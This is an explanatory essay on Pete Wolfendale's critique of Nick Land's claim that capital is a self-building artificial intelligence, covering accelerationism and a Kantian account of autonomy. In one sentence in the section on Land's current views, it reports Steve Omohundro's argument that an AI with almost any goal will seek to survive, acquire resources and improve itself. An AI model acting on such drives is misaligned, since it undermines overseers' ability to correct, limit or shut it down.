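# Pete Wolfendale's critique of Nick Land and the idea of capital as an inhuman intelligence

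## Nick Land's case that capitalism is an artificial intelligence

Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher who holds that capitalism is an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of markets and machines and treats human beings as material it can use up. He uses "capital" to mean the whole self-expanding circuit of markets and technology, rather than the ordinary sense of wealth that people invest to produce more wealth. The British philosopher Pete Wolfendale shares Land's hostility to the idea of a fixed human nature but denies that capital is the agent of history. Wolfendale works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, G. W. F. Hegel and the contemporary American Robert Brandom, and he is a neorationalist, meaning that he treats reason as a social practice that can outgrow its human form.

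Vincent Lê, a Melbourne philosopher who has written a book on Land, recounts Land's career in *The no-human future* (2026). Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where in 1995 he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective interested in cyberculture, science fiction and the occult. He resigned in the late 1990s, later moved to Shanghai, and became a leading writer of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of the online right. His essays of the 1990s had few readers until Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier edited them as *Fanged Noumena* (2011). (Brassier is now a neorationalist.) Land's position is usually called accelerationism, a family of views holding that the transforming processes of modern capitalism or technology should or will be pushed further rather than resisted. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term in 2010 as a criticism.

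### Thermostats and howling microphones

Land builds his argument on cybernetics, the study of systems whose outputs return as inputs. Negative feedback counteracts disturbances. A thermostat, the standard example, turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it gets too warm.

A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker does the opposite. It picks up a faint noise, the amplifier makes the noise louder, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone. If each trip multiplies the sound by 1.1, fifty trips multiply it by about 117, and the trips take milliseconds. The resulting howl is an example of positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. The howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its maximum power, and every real runaway process has some limit of this kind. In "Teleoplexy" (2014), Land describes modernity as an explosion but concedes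 that explosions hardly ever last, so he expects modern government to consist mostly of attempts to control this one.

Land argues, most briefly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), that commerce and industry have historically formed a feedback loop like the microphone's. Trade pays for machinery, machinery produces more goods to trade, and each round makes the next one bigger and faster. Custom, family and the state mostly work like the thermostat and counteract change.

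### What Land takes from Deleuze and Guattari

Land takes the word "deterritorialization" from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972. It means, roughly, the loosening of people and things from the social forms that held them in place. For example, a field that a family has worked by custom for centuries becomes a plot for sale, and the family members become wage earners who could live anywhere. Reterritorialization is the reverse movement, which creates new borders and national loyalties and revives the cult of the family. Land maps the pair onto the two kinds of feedback, and he calls deterritorialization the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about.

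Land treats a passage of *Anti-Oedipus* as a founding text. In it, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw poor countries from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin had advised, or to go further with the market's own movement and "accelerate the process". Land asserts the second option, which they had posed only as a question.

Land's reading of *Anti-Oedipus* is selective. Linartas Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, points out that the book itself warns against taking its "machines" for ordinary technical or cybernetic ones, and that Land dismisses the warnings about deterritorialization in Deleuze and Guattari's later book, *A Thousand Plateaus*. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê raised a similar worry with Land, asking whether Deleuze and Guattari don't say that states, nations and families all come back under capitalism. Land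 replied that he doesn't really care what they wanted, and that they have "absolutely zero authority" for him. That is a fair answer to a charge of bad scholarship, but it also means that the case for capitalism as an intelligence can't rely on the authority of *Anti-Oedipus* and has to succeed as an argument about economics.

### From reinvested profit to an inhuman intelligence

Lê gives the clearest statement of the argument's economic core, and Land says he agrees with a huge amount of it. If one bakery owner spends the year's profit on a holiday house and another buys a better oven, the second can sell cheaper bread the next year, and after a few more years the first has no profit left to spend. Neither owner needs to care about ovens for this to happen. Competition removes the firms that consume their profits and leaves the ones that reinvest them in the means of production. It also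 tests those investments, since nobody can be sure which oven is better until it has led to lower costs and higher profits. In "Teleoplexy" Land takes the same idea from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, for whom capital begins when people divert resources from immediate consumption into better equipment. Saving and technology are then two sides of one process, and Land thinks it is a mistake to discuss either alone.

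People first made ovens in order to have bread, but in a system of competing bakeries, selling bread is a way to pay for ovens, and better ovens are a way to survive and buy still better ones. Lê calls this a "means-ends reversal". Land puts it more bluntly: "It grows in order to grow." Personal greed has very little to do with it, since nobody has a use for a second ten billion dollars. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), one of the essays in *Fanged Noumena*, Land calls greed an obsolete psychological category and describes the tycoon who strives to double ten billion dollars as a "servo-mechanism", a device that steers towards a target. He adds in "Meltdown" (1994) that the rich do well out of this loop, but only as long as they do what profit requires.

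Land next claims that prices do the economy's thinking. When a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers who have never heard of the mine start using less of it. No planner has to collect the facts. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made this kind of unplanned order his main theme, and Land told Lê that for general outlook "Hayek is the guy". In "Machinic Desire" Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the productive system, and he compares abolishing them to curing a worker's false beliefs by cutting out his cortex. Lê notes that another Austrian economist, Ludwig von Mises, also accepted that market order emerges without a plan, but always traced it back to the conscious decisions of individual people and rejected the picture of the market as an autonomous machine. Land praises Lê's comparison of the two economists but never addresses Mises's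 objection.

Land's case for calling capitalism an *artificial* intelligence draws on a contrast in "Meltdown" between two ways of building AI. Expert systems follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. "Connectionist" systems, the neural networks from which today's language models descend, organise themselves from the bottom up and do things their makers did not foresee. In "Cybergothic", another essay of the period, Land writes that government resembles the first kind. On this picture, the market belongs with the second. It has no central programmer, improves by trial and elimination, and is made of contracts, machines and money. In a 2017 interview that Tuomas quotes, Land said that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same phenomenon and the same process.

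That sentence can be read as two claims, one much stronger than the other. The Dangerous Maybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, takes it to mean that capitalism is the process by which artificial superintelligence becomes actual. This weaker claim is easier to believe, since competing firms do invest their profits in building AI. The stronger claim is that the market is already an intelligence, whatever it goes on to build. Land needs at least some of the stronger claim, because he wants to say that capital uses people. To describe how it could, he writes in "Meltdown" of capital's "teleonomy", a biologist's term for purposiveness without a designer. He later coined "teleoplexy" for the way a self-reinforcing process comes to behave as if it had purposes of its own.

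Land argues that people who noticed all this and wanted to stop would have to stop together. He told Lê that capitalism began in the quarrelling city-states of northern Italy. A military engineer turned away by one city could sell his invention to its rival, so no city could safely turn him away. Land thinks capitalism has depended on such failures of coordination ever since.

The last step in Land's argument is that capital will stop needing people. Firms count human work as a wage cost, and they buy machines to cut costs. In "Meltdown", Land writes of capital that "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." He models this takeover on a theory of the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first replicators were clay crystals, which helped to assemble the components of DNA, and that DNA then spread without the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested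 that machines may now displace DNA in the same way. If that is right, Land has grounds for calling mankind capital's "temporary host".

Land attaches a condition that readers who quote his scarier lines usually leave out. In "Cybergothic" he says that technical systems remain parasites on human society as long as they cannot reproduce themselves. The clay became dispensable only once DNA could copy itself without it. Likewise, capital can do without people only if machines can mine, build, power and repair machines, so the disposal of humanity is a forecast about engineering and doesn't follow from the logic of profit alone. The first step of the argument also has a gap, because societies do not feed all their output back into production. Land himself complains about this. He told Lê that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs and spend the eggs on other things, which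 dampens the feedback.

### How the future could act on the past

In "Machinic Desire," Land writes that what humans see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Some of this has a literal meaning.

People act on expectations. An investor who buys shares in an AI company today pays for earnings that may arrive in ten years, and the money helps build what the investor expects. Land calls ideas that generate their own reality "hyperstition", as Matthew d'Ancona explains in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. The causes here all lie in the present, though they are beliefs about the future.

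In a second, deeper sense, the end of a process explains its beginning, in a manner of speaking. A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts, so we can predict where it will end up from the bowl's low point without knowing the details of the drop. Neon Vagabond's *Trying to explain teleoplexy and retrocausality*, a blog post by a self-declared beginner, finds this sense in Land: a loop that keeps narrowing its own options has its end state built in from the start. This reading fits "Machinic Desire", where Land describes "control circuits passing through outcomes yet to come" but insists that the process is "efficient and not aspirational", and it doesn't require any signal to travel back in time. The reading works only if there is a single possible outcome, which would not be true if politics could halt capitalism for good.

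Land often means more than either of these. When Monica Sobchak interviewed him for *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025), she asked whether the time-travelling entities in his group's writings were allegorical. "They're not metaphors," he said. He offered weak support for this: a feeling that his old essays contained patterns he had not consciously put there, and a story about graduate students who invented a fake religion and then began to have unsettling experiences. No step in his argument about capital depends on this claim.

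### The description and the approval

Someone could accept everything so far and still be appalled by it, and Land himself was once hostile to capitalism. According to Lê in *The no-human future*, he favoured insurrection against it around 1988, but by 1993 he had decided that it was the better weapon against his real target, humanity's habit of placing itself at the centre of reality. Tuomas also finds capital at the heart of Land's work from 1988 to 2018 and thinks that only his attitude to it changed.

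Someone can also share Land's approval of capitalism without accepting his description of it. Land describes a machine that does not serve people, but the investor Marc Andreessen, who names Land as a "patron saint" of his techno-optimism, wrote in 2023 that the "techno-capital machine" does serve them and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

Land plainly supports capitalism. He wrote in 2017 that the point of analysing it is to do more of it, and he has called for "ever more uninhibited marketization" since "Machinic Desire". When asked for his reasons, he tends to reject the question. When Lê remarked that whether one is *for* all this is beside the point, Land answered, "Totally." He told Sobchak that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that don't apply, and that "you can't command the process, but you can move with it."

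Land comes closest to an argument in "Meltdown", where he says that judging an infection from the outside requires some insulation from it. On this view, capital has already shaped the desires and standards people would use to judge it, so no one can judge it from outside. That may be right, but if it disqualifies capital's critics, it also disqualifies its enthusiasts, and Land's support for capital is no better grounded than a socialist's objection to it. The fact that a process will continue is also not a reason to help it along.

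### What Land says now

Land still holds this view. d'Ancona reports that in a series of podcast appearances in 2025, Land drew on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argues that an AI with almost any goal will also seek to survive, acquire resources and improve its own thinking. Land calls the drive to improve its own thinking "transcendental", in line with his older idea that intelligence has a will-to-think, a drive to increase itself. He has also found a new audience. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* reports that Richard Craib, the founder of a hedge fund that lets AI make its trades, provided the flight for Land's first public appearance in the United States since 2016.

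Land's confidence has changed, as his conversation with Lê shows, and Lê now takes the thesis further than Land does. According to Cameron Hurst's *Land Down Under* (2026), Lê wrote most of his book *Unknown Lands* (2025) in 2017 and 2018. In a 2023 interview, which he reposted under the title *Capitalism as Singularity*, he argued that the technological singularity has already happened. He proposed to Land that capitalism, if the word means the reversal of means and ends plus competitive selection, is a necessary condition of any goal-directed intelligence. On this view, politics can only speed capitalism up or slow it down. Lê therefore describes communism, fascism and social democracy as three "friendly AI" projects, attempts to cancel or tame an artificial intelligence that is already running, and Land agrees that AI safety and anti-capitalism are at least "strongly analogous".

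Land disputes the idea that capitalism is invulnerable, though. He says that for years politics seemed to him to be destroying capitalism, and that this despair has seemed "a bit overstated" since large language models arrived. He borrows the anthropologist Pierre Clastres's idea that all human societies are devices for fending off capitalism, which makes its escape in Europe an anomaly in which society failed to contain it. He says China was "stupendously good" at preventing capitalism, and that a China without rivals might well suppress it again. Yet he also says that capitalism "has already taken the future and is flowing back to us". To hold both views, he draws on Calvinist theology, in which God has settled everything in advance and people must still act as though the outcome were open. He admits that the Calvinists never worked out how the two fit together.

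## Wolfendale's rival account of what should be accelerated

Wolfendale agrees with Land that parts of modern life should go faster, but disagrees about which parts. He is a left-accelerationist, meaning he wants people to free technology and collective reason from capitalism and develop them further, towards a post-capitalist society. Land thinks this makes no sense because he sees technology and capitalism as one process.

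In *Artificial reason*, a review of Wolfendale's latest book, Georgie Newson (2026) notes that Wolfendale lost his university post when Newcastle's philosophy department collapsed, and that most of his work of the past decade has circulated as blog posts and social media threads. His main statement on accelerationism is a blog post, "So, Accelerationism, What's All That About?" It responds to a review of *#Accelerate*, an anthology published by Urbanomic in 2014 that runs from Marx through Land to younger writers on the left.

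Wolfendale returned to the subject in August 2024 in The Gradient's *Pete Wolfendale* (2024), a podcast interview of nearly three hours. In October 2025, Urbanomic published *The Revenge of Reason*, a collection of his essays from 2010 to 2025, which he discussed with the website Rorotoko in 2026. The notes to a May 2025 episode of the podcast Disintegrator also list a "Pete Wolfendale Nick Land Debate".

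### Leaving capitalism the way people left feudalism

In a definition of accelerationism that Newson quotes from the book, Wolfendale says the transition from capitalism to whatever follows should resemble the one from feudalism to capitalism, "a complex process that can and should be accelerated". He contrasts this with the idea of a radical break after which everything starts again.

Feudalism ended gradually. English lords came to take money rents instead of labour on their fields, and serfdom had almost disappeared by 1600 without any law abolishing it. Merchants and bankers did business for centuries in a society that lords still ran. People could also speed up the process, as the French National Assembly did in August 1789 when it voted to abolish feudal privileges. If capitalism ends in a similar way, its successor will develop within it, and people can speed up that development without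 waiting for a collapse.

The comparison with the end of feudalism is awkward for Wolfendale in one respect. He needs people to bring about post-capitalism more or less on purpose, but the merchants of fifteenth-century Florence were trying to get rich, not to build capitalism. Land can accept this history, since his own account starts in the same Italian cities.

### Why making things worse doesn't help

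Many people think accelerationists want to make life under capitalism so miserable that people revolt. Malcolm Harris, whose review provoked Wolfendale's post, read the anthology in roughly this way. On this reading, capitalism gives workers a shrinking share until everyone can see that the owners are parasites, and the workers then take over. Anyone who wants that to happen should therefore hasten capitalism's collapse.

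Wolfendale replied that nobody in the anthology had ever held this position. Land likes capitalism and wants more of it, and he isn't waiting for it to collapse. Deleuze and Guattari wrote that nothing has ever died of contradictions. Wolfendale argues that even if Marx thought capitalism's collapse was inevitable, he would not have concluded that people should hasten it. *Accelerationism and the Limits of Technological Determinism* (Greg Sharzer, 2018) quotes the post's summary that accelerationists disagree severely about what to accelerate, but "it is not contradictions".

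He also gives a reason to think the strategy would fail. In the 2008 financial crisis, millions of people saw how badly the system could treat them, yet neoliberalism, the politics of privatisation and deregulated markets, became more entrenched. This one case shows that crises don't automatically lead to revolution, though not that they never do. Wolfendale adds that people have to plan their way out of environmental and economic crises, so making these crises worse would be perverse.

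Wolfendale's ally Alex Williams, who wrote the founding manifesto of left-accelerationism with Nick Srnicek in 2013, describes Land differently. In his e-flux essay of the same year, "Escape Velocities", he presents Land as the extreme case of "the worse the better". Wolfendale's description is closer to what Land wrote. Land expects the process to be terrible for human beings, but he has never recommended it as a way of getting rid of capitalism.

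Marxist economics gives another reason to doubt that crises will end capitalism, and Sharzer complains that accelerationists have neglected it. Suppose a firm spends £50 on machines and £50 on wages, and its workers produce £50 of value beyond their wages. Its profit is 50%. If the firm moves to £80 of machines and £20 of wages, and only labour adds new value, as Marx believed, the surplus falls to £20 and the profit to 20%. Each firm automates to get ahead of its rivals, and together they lower the general rate of profit until there is a crisis. The crisis puts people out of work, which makes labour cheaper, and destroys old equipment, which makes investment profitable again. Most economists today reject Marx's assumption about labour. On his terms, though, a slump is part of how capitalism recovers, and deepening one might only speed up the recovery.

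### Prometheanism and Silicon Valley

The political ideal behind Wolfendale's accelerationism is Prometheanism, the view that nobody should accept a limit on human beings merely because it is natural. The name comes from the Titan who stole fire from the gods. According to Newson, Wolfendale quotes the *Xenofeminist Manifesto*'s line "If nature is unjust, change nature" and supports access to hormones, surgery and endocrine blockers for people who want to change their sexual characteristics.

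In the March 2026 instalment of the Rorotoko interview, Wolfendale extends the same attitude to institutions. He understands reason as, above all, the ability to revise the rules by which people think and live. He treats no institution as a foundation, and gives the way schools examine their pupils as an example. He doesn't mention capitalism there, but his reasoning plainly covers it, so people may also rethink private ownership of factories and data centres.

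This helps explain why Wolfendale would want to distance himself from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a Silicon Valley current whose followers want markets to speed up technology, especially AI. The Gradient's outline of the 2024 interview lists about nine minutes on e/acc and another two on "Prometheanism vs. e/acc". Wolfendale's published definition already implies a large difference, because he treats the market as one more thing that people might outgrow. An e/acc supporter can share his impatience with natural limits and still treat the market as permanent, as Andreessen does when he praises the "techno-capital machine".

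It is much less clear how they would do so. Newson finds the book's Promethean essays strong on rhetoric but thin on economics and tactics. Newson also doubts that Wolfendale's idea of freedom, which is based on choosing one's own goals, leads to left-wing politics in particular.

### Who does the creating

Land credits capital with the inventiveness of the modern world. Left-accelerationists reply that people create things by cooperating, and that capital captures what they create. *Accelerate* (2020), a blog essay with nearly the same name as the anthology, explains the dispute clearly. It attributes to both Wolfendale's post and Williams's essay the objection, which Lê also raised, that Land plays down the new structures capitalism puts in place of the old.

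Capitalism broke up the explicit ranks of feudal society but replaced them with divisions of wealth. It helped end European colonial rule, but global supply chains then distributed work and reward in much the same way as before. Mark Fisher, a member of Land's group at Warwick who later inspired left-accelerationists, called capitalism a "necessarily failed escape from feudalism". According to *Accelerate*, Fisher thought that capitalism changes material things quickly while holding back new social and cultural forms.

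The essay's main example is free software, which it takes from Gabriella Coleman's book *Coding Freedom* (2013). Some programmers released their work under "copyleft" licences, which use copyright law to let anyone copy and change a program, on the condition that anyone who distributes a changed version grants everybody else the same permission. A company therefore can't close off the code and sell it as private property. The big technology firms of the time tried hard to obstruct this with legal measures, but failed.

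Other companies found a way to profit without owning the code. IBM adopted Debian, a free operating system, and assigned several developers to work on it full time. By paying their salaries, IBM gained influence over Debian's direction and the use of work that hundreds of other people did for free. Facebook later gave away React, its toolkit for building web interfaces, which *Accelerate* takes as a sign that the brand had become worth more than the code. Programmers began contributing to free projects partly to impress employers. Founders of technology giants now call themselves hackers, a word that once meant people who fought the corporate takeover of technology.

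This is good evidence against the claim that only the pursuit of profit produces anything new. People wrote important software, and invented a new kind of licence, without owning the result. The example is weaker evidence that capital merely captures what others make. IBM's developers wrote code too, and the volunteers worked on computers that companies had designed and sold. Debian also remained free to copy, so IBM did not take it away from anyone. IBM gained a say in the project's direction and a share of its benefits, which is real power, but milder than "parasite" suggests. Nobody knows how far free software would have got without corporate money, so we can't tell whether capital adds more than it takes.

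The two sides also agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Land, too, has called technical systems parasites on human society. He expects that to change, while left-accelerationists think people could remove the parasite and keep the machines.

*Accelerate* reports that Land saw the internet's domination by companies like Facebook as a temporary blip that the blockchain would soon end. That forecast looks wrong so far. A 2025 essay in e-flux still describes corporate domination of online space, naming Google, Amazon and Netflix.

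### Williams's case against Land

The arguments in this part are Williams's, and they go further than Wolfendale's post. Williams starts with the new structures that replace the old. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan deregulated markets while praising Victorian family values, and Land's theory gives those values no role. Williams then claims that capitalism has stopped producing the innovation Land relied on and now offers little more than slightly better consumer gadgets. This was a fair complaint in 2013, but it is much harder to defend now that private companies have built the language models that revived Land's confidence.

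A better argument distinguishes speed from acceleration, terms that Williams uses in his own sense. He argues that capitalism moves quickly but only within fixed limits, like a train that can only go where there is track, because every novelty has to serve further accumulation. Real acceleration would include the ability to go beyond those limits. This objection still holds now that AI has arrived, since a company that can build an astonishing machine still has to ask whether it will make money.

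Williams connects this with two ideas of freedom. Negative freedom is the absence of interference, and positive freedom is the ability to govern oneself. A man who can't stop drinking, and whom nobody tries to stop, has negative freedom but lacks positive freedom. On Williams's reading, Land wants negative freedom for capital, so human beings should not interfere with it. Williams wants positive freedom for people, who would use what they know about society and technology to govern themselves better.

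Williams also borrows a technical objection from Reza Negarestani, another neorationalist. Land's runaway process depends on computation, and digital computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements. Nature is continuous, and in a system like the weather a tiny rounding error can grow until the forecast is useless. The premise about forecasting is right, but the objection to Land is weak, because a process can grow explosively without any computer being able to predict it, and firms have never needed perfect models to make money.

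Wolfendale takes a stronger philosophical point from Brassier. If thinking is just one more force in the world, then so is Land's theory. It could excite readers, but Land would have no grounds for claiming that it is true, or that capital really is the agent of history.

In place of Land's programme, Williams proposes to take over the existing systems of finance, production and logistics and put them to collective use. He is impatient with leftists who prefer local, face-to-face democracy, which he thinks makes people feel good about losing. He even wants to borrow hyperstition from Land's group by depicting a post-capitalist future attractive enough for people to work towards.

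### Land's reply

Land answered the left-accelerationists in 2017, in the short introduction to accelerationism that also sets out his feedback argument. "The auto-destruction of capitalism is what capitalism is," he writes. Capitalism constantly ruins its own firms, trades and techniques to replace them, and he thinks it does this more thoroughly than any revolution could. For him, destroying capitalism and intensifying it are therefore the same thing. He says Williams and Srnicek can separate their project from his only by drawing an artificial line between capitalism and technological acceleration. He adds that left-accelerationism seems to have turned back into ordinary socialist politics.

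The slogan works better against Harris's imaginary accelerationist than against Williams. Pointing out that capitalism constantly destroys particular firms doesn't answer Williams's complaint, which is about the rule that stays the same through all these changes. The move from film to digital sensors ruined Kodak, but the companies that replaced it also had shareholders and had to make a profit.

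Land's remark about the artificial line is more serious. If technology advances only where firms compete for profit, then left-accelerationists want to speed it up while removing what drives it. Williams's own essay contains a counterexample, though he uses it for another purpose. The Soviet and American space programmes made astounding advances for decades, until political pressure and budget cuts sent them into decline in the 1970s. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into orbit without firms competing for profit.

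So technology can advance quickly without the profit motive. Land could reply that the two governments were racing each other and that their funding ran out when the rivalry eased, which fits his belief that modernity depends on rivals who can't agree to stop. If he is right, a post-capitalist society would need another source of pressure, and Wolfendale's definition of accelerationism doesn't provide one.

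### Whether anyone can steer

Unconditional accelerationists reject both camps because they doubt that people can direct the process. Vincent Garton, in "Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis", argues that human agency counts for very little next to the accumulation of capital and the growing complexity of society. He says the world will "route around our decisions", so people may as well pursue whatever they find good or interesting, knowing that it mainly serves ends other than their own. *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* describes the left and right versions as differently coloured carts put before the same horse. Its "anti-praxis" means acting outside the institutions that accelerationism had set out to criticise, rather than doing nothing, and the essay treats the attempt to turn accelerationism into an institutional programme as a mistake.

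Part of the case is that people can't steer capitalism because it forms them, so they can't stand outside it. But a regulator doesn't have to be outside the system it regulates. A thermostat, for example, is inside the house it heats. Williams also concedes that nobody will ever master society with complete knowledge, and asks only that people model the range of possible results before they intervene. Another problem is that almost nothing could count against Garton's claim. If a government changes the course of technology, he can always say that the world will bypass the change later.

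Land's own examples suggest that politics matters more than this. If China prevented capitalism, as he believes it did, then collective decisions do affect the process, though stopping something is easier than guiding it. Sharzer recalls Leon Trotsky's account of Tsarist Russia, which imported large modern factories and skipped much of the slow development that England had gone through. The factories did not modernise the government, and by Trotsky's account they helped the Tsars stay in power longer. Sharzer concludes that accelerationism is still possible without technological determinism, provided that it treats capitalist development as a political struggle. Wolfendale seems to accept this much, since he says that capitalism won't destroy itself and that people need to plan. He has yet to say who would do the planning, or how they would win the power to carry it out.

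## Whether capital is an agent with purposes of its own

Whether people can steer capitalism depends partly on what sort of thing it is. In Tuomas's summary of Land's picture, capital escapes from human beings and becomes an independent agent with its own goals. Wolfendale set out a theory of what an agent is in an essay for Aeon in March 2026. The essay is about AI and never mentions Land or capital, so anyone using it against Land has to complete the argument themselves.

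### Planning and choosing

Wolfendale calls it a convenient analogy to say that a bacterium "chooses" to swim towards food, or that a thermostat "decides" to switch on the boiler. A crow that makes a hook to scoop out grubs, or a chess program that gives up its queen to set a trap, seems to him closer to actual reasoning. Both use the means available to reach a set goal under fixed constraints, such as scarcity and competition. Decision theory, the mathematics of picking the best option, describes this kind of planning.

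People can also ask which goals they should have. Wolfendale calls this capacity autonomy and follows Kant in defining it as giving laws to oneself. In his account, autonomous people have many projects and principles, which they revise when these conflict. He rejects two simpler pictures of autonomy. A person who chose every priority at once, free of all influence from biology and society, would have no reason to prefer anything, so the choice would be arbitrary. A person with one supreme priority, such as survival or pleasure, would not really be choosing, because nature or upbringing would have fixed that priority.

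Wolfendale told Rorotoko that he is "a computationalist at heart", meaning that he thinks the mind is computational. In *Incarnation*, an interview printed in his book, he discusses people who think AI can't be intelligent without a body, either because living matter is special or because a mind needs a lived body to give it a grip on the world. According to Newson, Wolfendale thinks the exchange of reasons could run on any material. So he can't object to Land on the grounds that capital is a machine, or that it consists of contracts instead of neurons.

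Newson uses a phrase from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, to say that the "goal" of a system without autonomy is just "what it does". Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but its sensor is faulty and the room always settles at 23. The householder says the thermostat is broken, but by Ashby's definition its goal is 23 degrees, because that is the temperature it maintains. Only the householder can recognise a mistake. An autonomous being can notice its own failures because it represents how the world ought to be as well as how it is.

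In the book, as Newson reports it, animals and current AI systems have goals only by analogy. The Aeon essay is less strict, and in it the crow and the chess program already do something like real reasoning. This difference matters for capital because a company can plan at least as well as a crow.

### From a thermostat to a market

If the price of gas doubles one winter, a household thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps heating the house to 20 degrees. It doesn't plan for the bill, and it can't judge whether 20 degrees is a sensible temperature or choose a different one.

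A chess program plans by looking ahead through many possible moves, scoring the positions they lead to and playing the move with the best prospects. In a thin sense it even represents how things ought to be, since it ranks some positions above others, but its programmers decided that winning was what counted. It can't change that goal, whereas a father playing against his daughter can decide halfway through that he would rather she enjoyed the game. Wolfendale also points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess champion, would never try to win by flipping the board or bribing a judge. The problem its makers gave it limits the ways it can pursue its goal, as well as setting the goal itself.

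Suppose the managers of a company that makes gas boilers expect customers to switch to electric heat pumps, so they borrow money, retrain the fitters and build a new factory. They have targets and can see when they miss them. So the firm plans and represents how things ought to be, at least for the firm. It is harder to say whether it can revise its end. Moving from boilers to heat pumps only changes the means of making a profit, much as Nokia's move from wood pulp to mobile phones did. Occasionally a company does change its end. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave it to a trust and a non-profit organisation, so that any profit the company doesn't reinvest goes to environmental causes.

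A firm can do this because it contains people who can speak for it. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* (2018), Wolfendale discusses the ability of human groups to represent themselves collectively, "to say 'we'", and to divide and unite as needed. A board of directors has this ability, though he isn't writing about companies. It can say "we should stop doing this" and hold a vote. The firm's autonomy comes from its members, and competition limits how much of it they can use. If a boiler maker with thin margins gave away its profits, it might never build the heat pump factory.

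When gas becomes expensive, the market as a whole adapts. Heat pump makers expand and households insulate their lofts without anyone coordinating them. Wolfendale could call this intelligent without weakening his argument, since he thinks many systems solve problems they haven't chosen. But firms and traders do the planning, and prices emerge from their combined plans. A price reflects what people will pay, which is different from what anyone ought to pay. If pensioners can't afford to heat their homes, demand falls and the market clears. People can call that a failure, as the householder did with the thermostat, but the standard is theirs. The market also has no board or similar body through which it could decide, as a "we", to stop growing.

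Wolfendale's example of a person is Jonathan Gorard, a mathematical physicist who described on Twitter how he had always been the smartest person in the room until he got stuck on a hard problem that a fellow student solved at once. Gorard realised that he wasn't "that guy", and this freed him to leave pure mathematics for applied problems that he found more interesting. He responded to losing by changing his mind about which contest to be in, whereas a market responds to a firm's defeat by shrinking the firm and sending the money elsewhere.

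### The argument against Land

Wolfendale's account yields an argument against the idea that capital has purposes of its own:

1. Only a being that can question and revise its ends has purposes of its own. (Wolfendale.)
2. To revise an end, a being has to represent how things ought to be and respond when it falls short. (Wolfendale, partly in Newson's account of him.)
3. If a system can't do this, its "goal" is just what it does, and talk of its purposes is an analogy. (Wolfendale, as Newson reports him.)
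4. Capital as a whole can't do this, although people and firms within it can. (Inferred.)
5. Competition fixes the one end that capital appears to have, growth, by removing firms that consume their profits. (Land and Lê's own description.)
6. Therefore capital has purposes only by analogy, and it is not an agent in the way that a person is. (Inferred.)

According to the fifth premise, growth is a single supreme priority that settles everything else. Wolfendale gives having such a priority as an example of not choosing for oneself.

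The fourth premise is easier to attack. The circuit that Land calls capital includes economists, engineers and central bankers who think about how the economy ought to work, and their thinking could be credited to capital. Tuomas quotes a line of Land's saying that technology increasingly thinks about itself. The best reply is probably that a group of people doesn't become a person without something to bring their judgements together and settle the conflicts between them, as a board does for a firm. A central bank does a little of this for a national economy, since it has an inflation target that politicians can change. But it is a public institution that corrects deviations, and Land counts such institutions among the brakes on capital.

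Newson attacks an earlier step in the theory, the sharp line between beings that reason and beings that don't. Wolfendale favours "predictive processing", a theory in cognitive science on which minds constantly predict what will happen and correct their errors. Many theorists in that field think all living things do this, so that even a slime mould creeping towards sugar has some minimal sense that the sugar is good. Newson suggests that autonomy comes in degrees, in which case capital might have a little of it. This helps Land less than it seems to, because he would still have to show that capital has more autonomy than a slime mould, and its size and power don't show that.

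Another of Newson's objections is more damaging. Wolfendale holds that reason depends on language, yet he denies that large language models understand reasons, even though they produce language fluently. To explain this, he seems to need some hidden feature of the mind's design that people have and the models lack. Newson uses this against Wolfendale's low opinion of animals, but it also makes the fourth premise less certain, because if using language doesn't prove that a system reasons, it is harder to be sure that a system without language can't reason.

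### Original work and chosen goals

In the Aeon essay, Wolfendale also assessed the AI of early 2026, writing that "at present, AI cannot replace human enquiry." His main example was AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists had to work out how to represent the problem before the system could search for answers. He thought people did the hard part, and he doubted that anyone could make discoveries in mathematics by brute force.

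His claim about choosing goals doesn't depend on that judgement, which may not hold for later systems. A machine that proves a famous conjecture on request has done original mathematics, but somebody else picked the conjecture. To show autonomy in Wolfendale's sense, the machine would have to ask whether the conjecture was worth proving and be able to drop it for a different problem.

In his essay, Wolfendale predicts that AI will soon invent rules and suggest experiments, but he says this doesn't amount to autonomy. He also thinks free action depends on free thought, so a machine that thinks more freely has presumably cleared one obstacle to autonomy. If some company did build an autonomous machine, Land could fairly say that capitalism had produced an inhuman agent. But that agent would be the machine, and paying for it would not make the market any more of a person.

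### As if it had purposes

Land could accept most of this without changing his position, because teleoplexy requires only that a process behave *as if* it had purposes. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without anyone planning it, and resistant infections kill more than a million people a year, even though evolution cannot legislate for itself. Likewise, if competition keeps selecting the firms that replace workers with machines, it can displace people without having purposes of its own.

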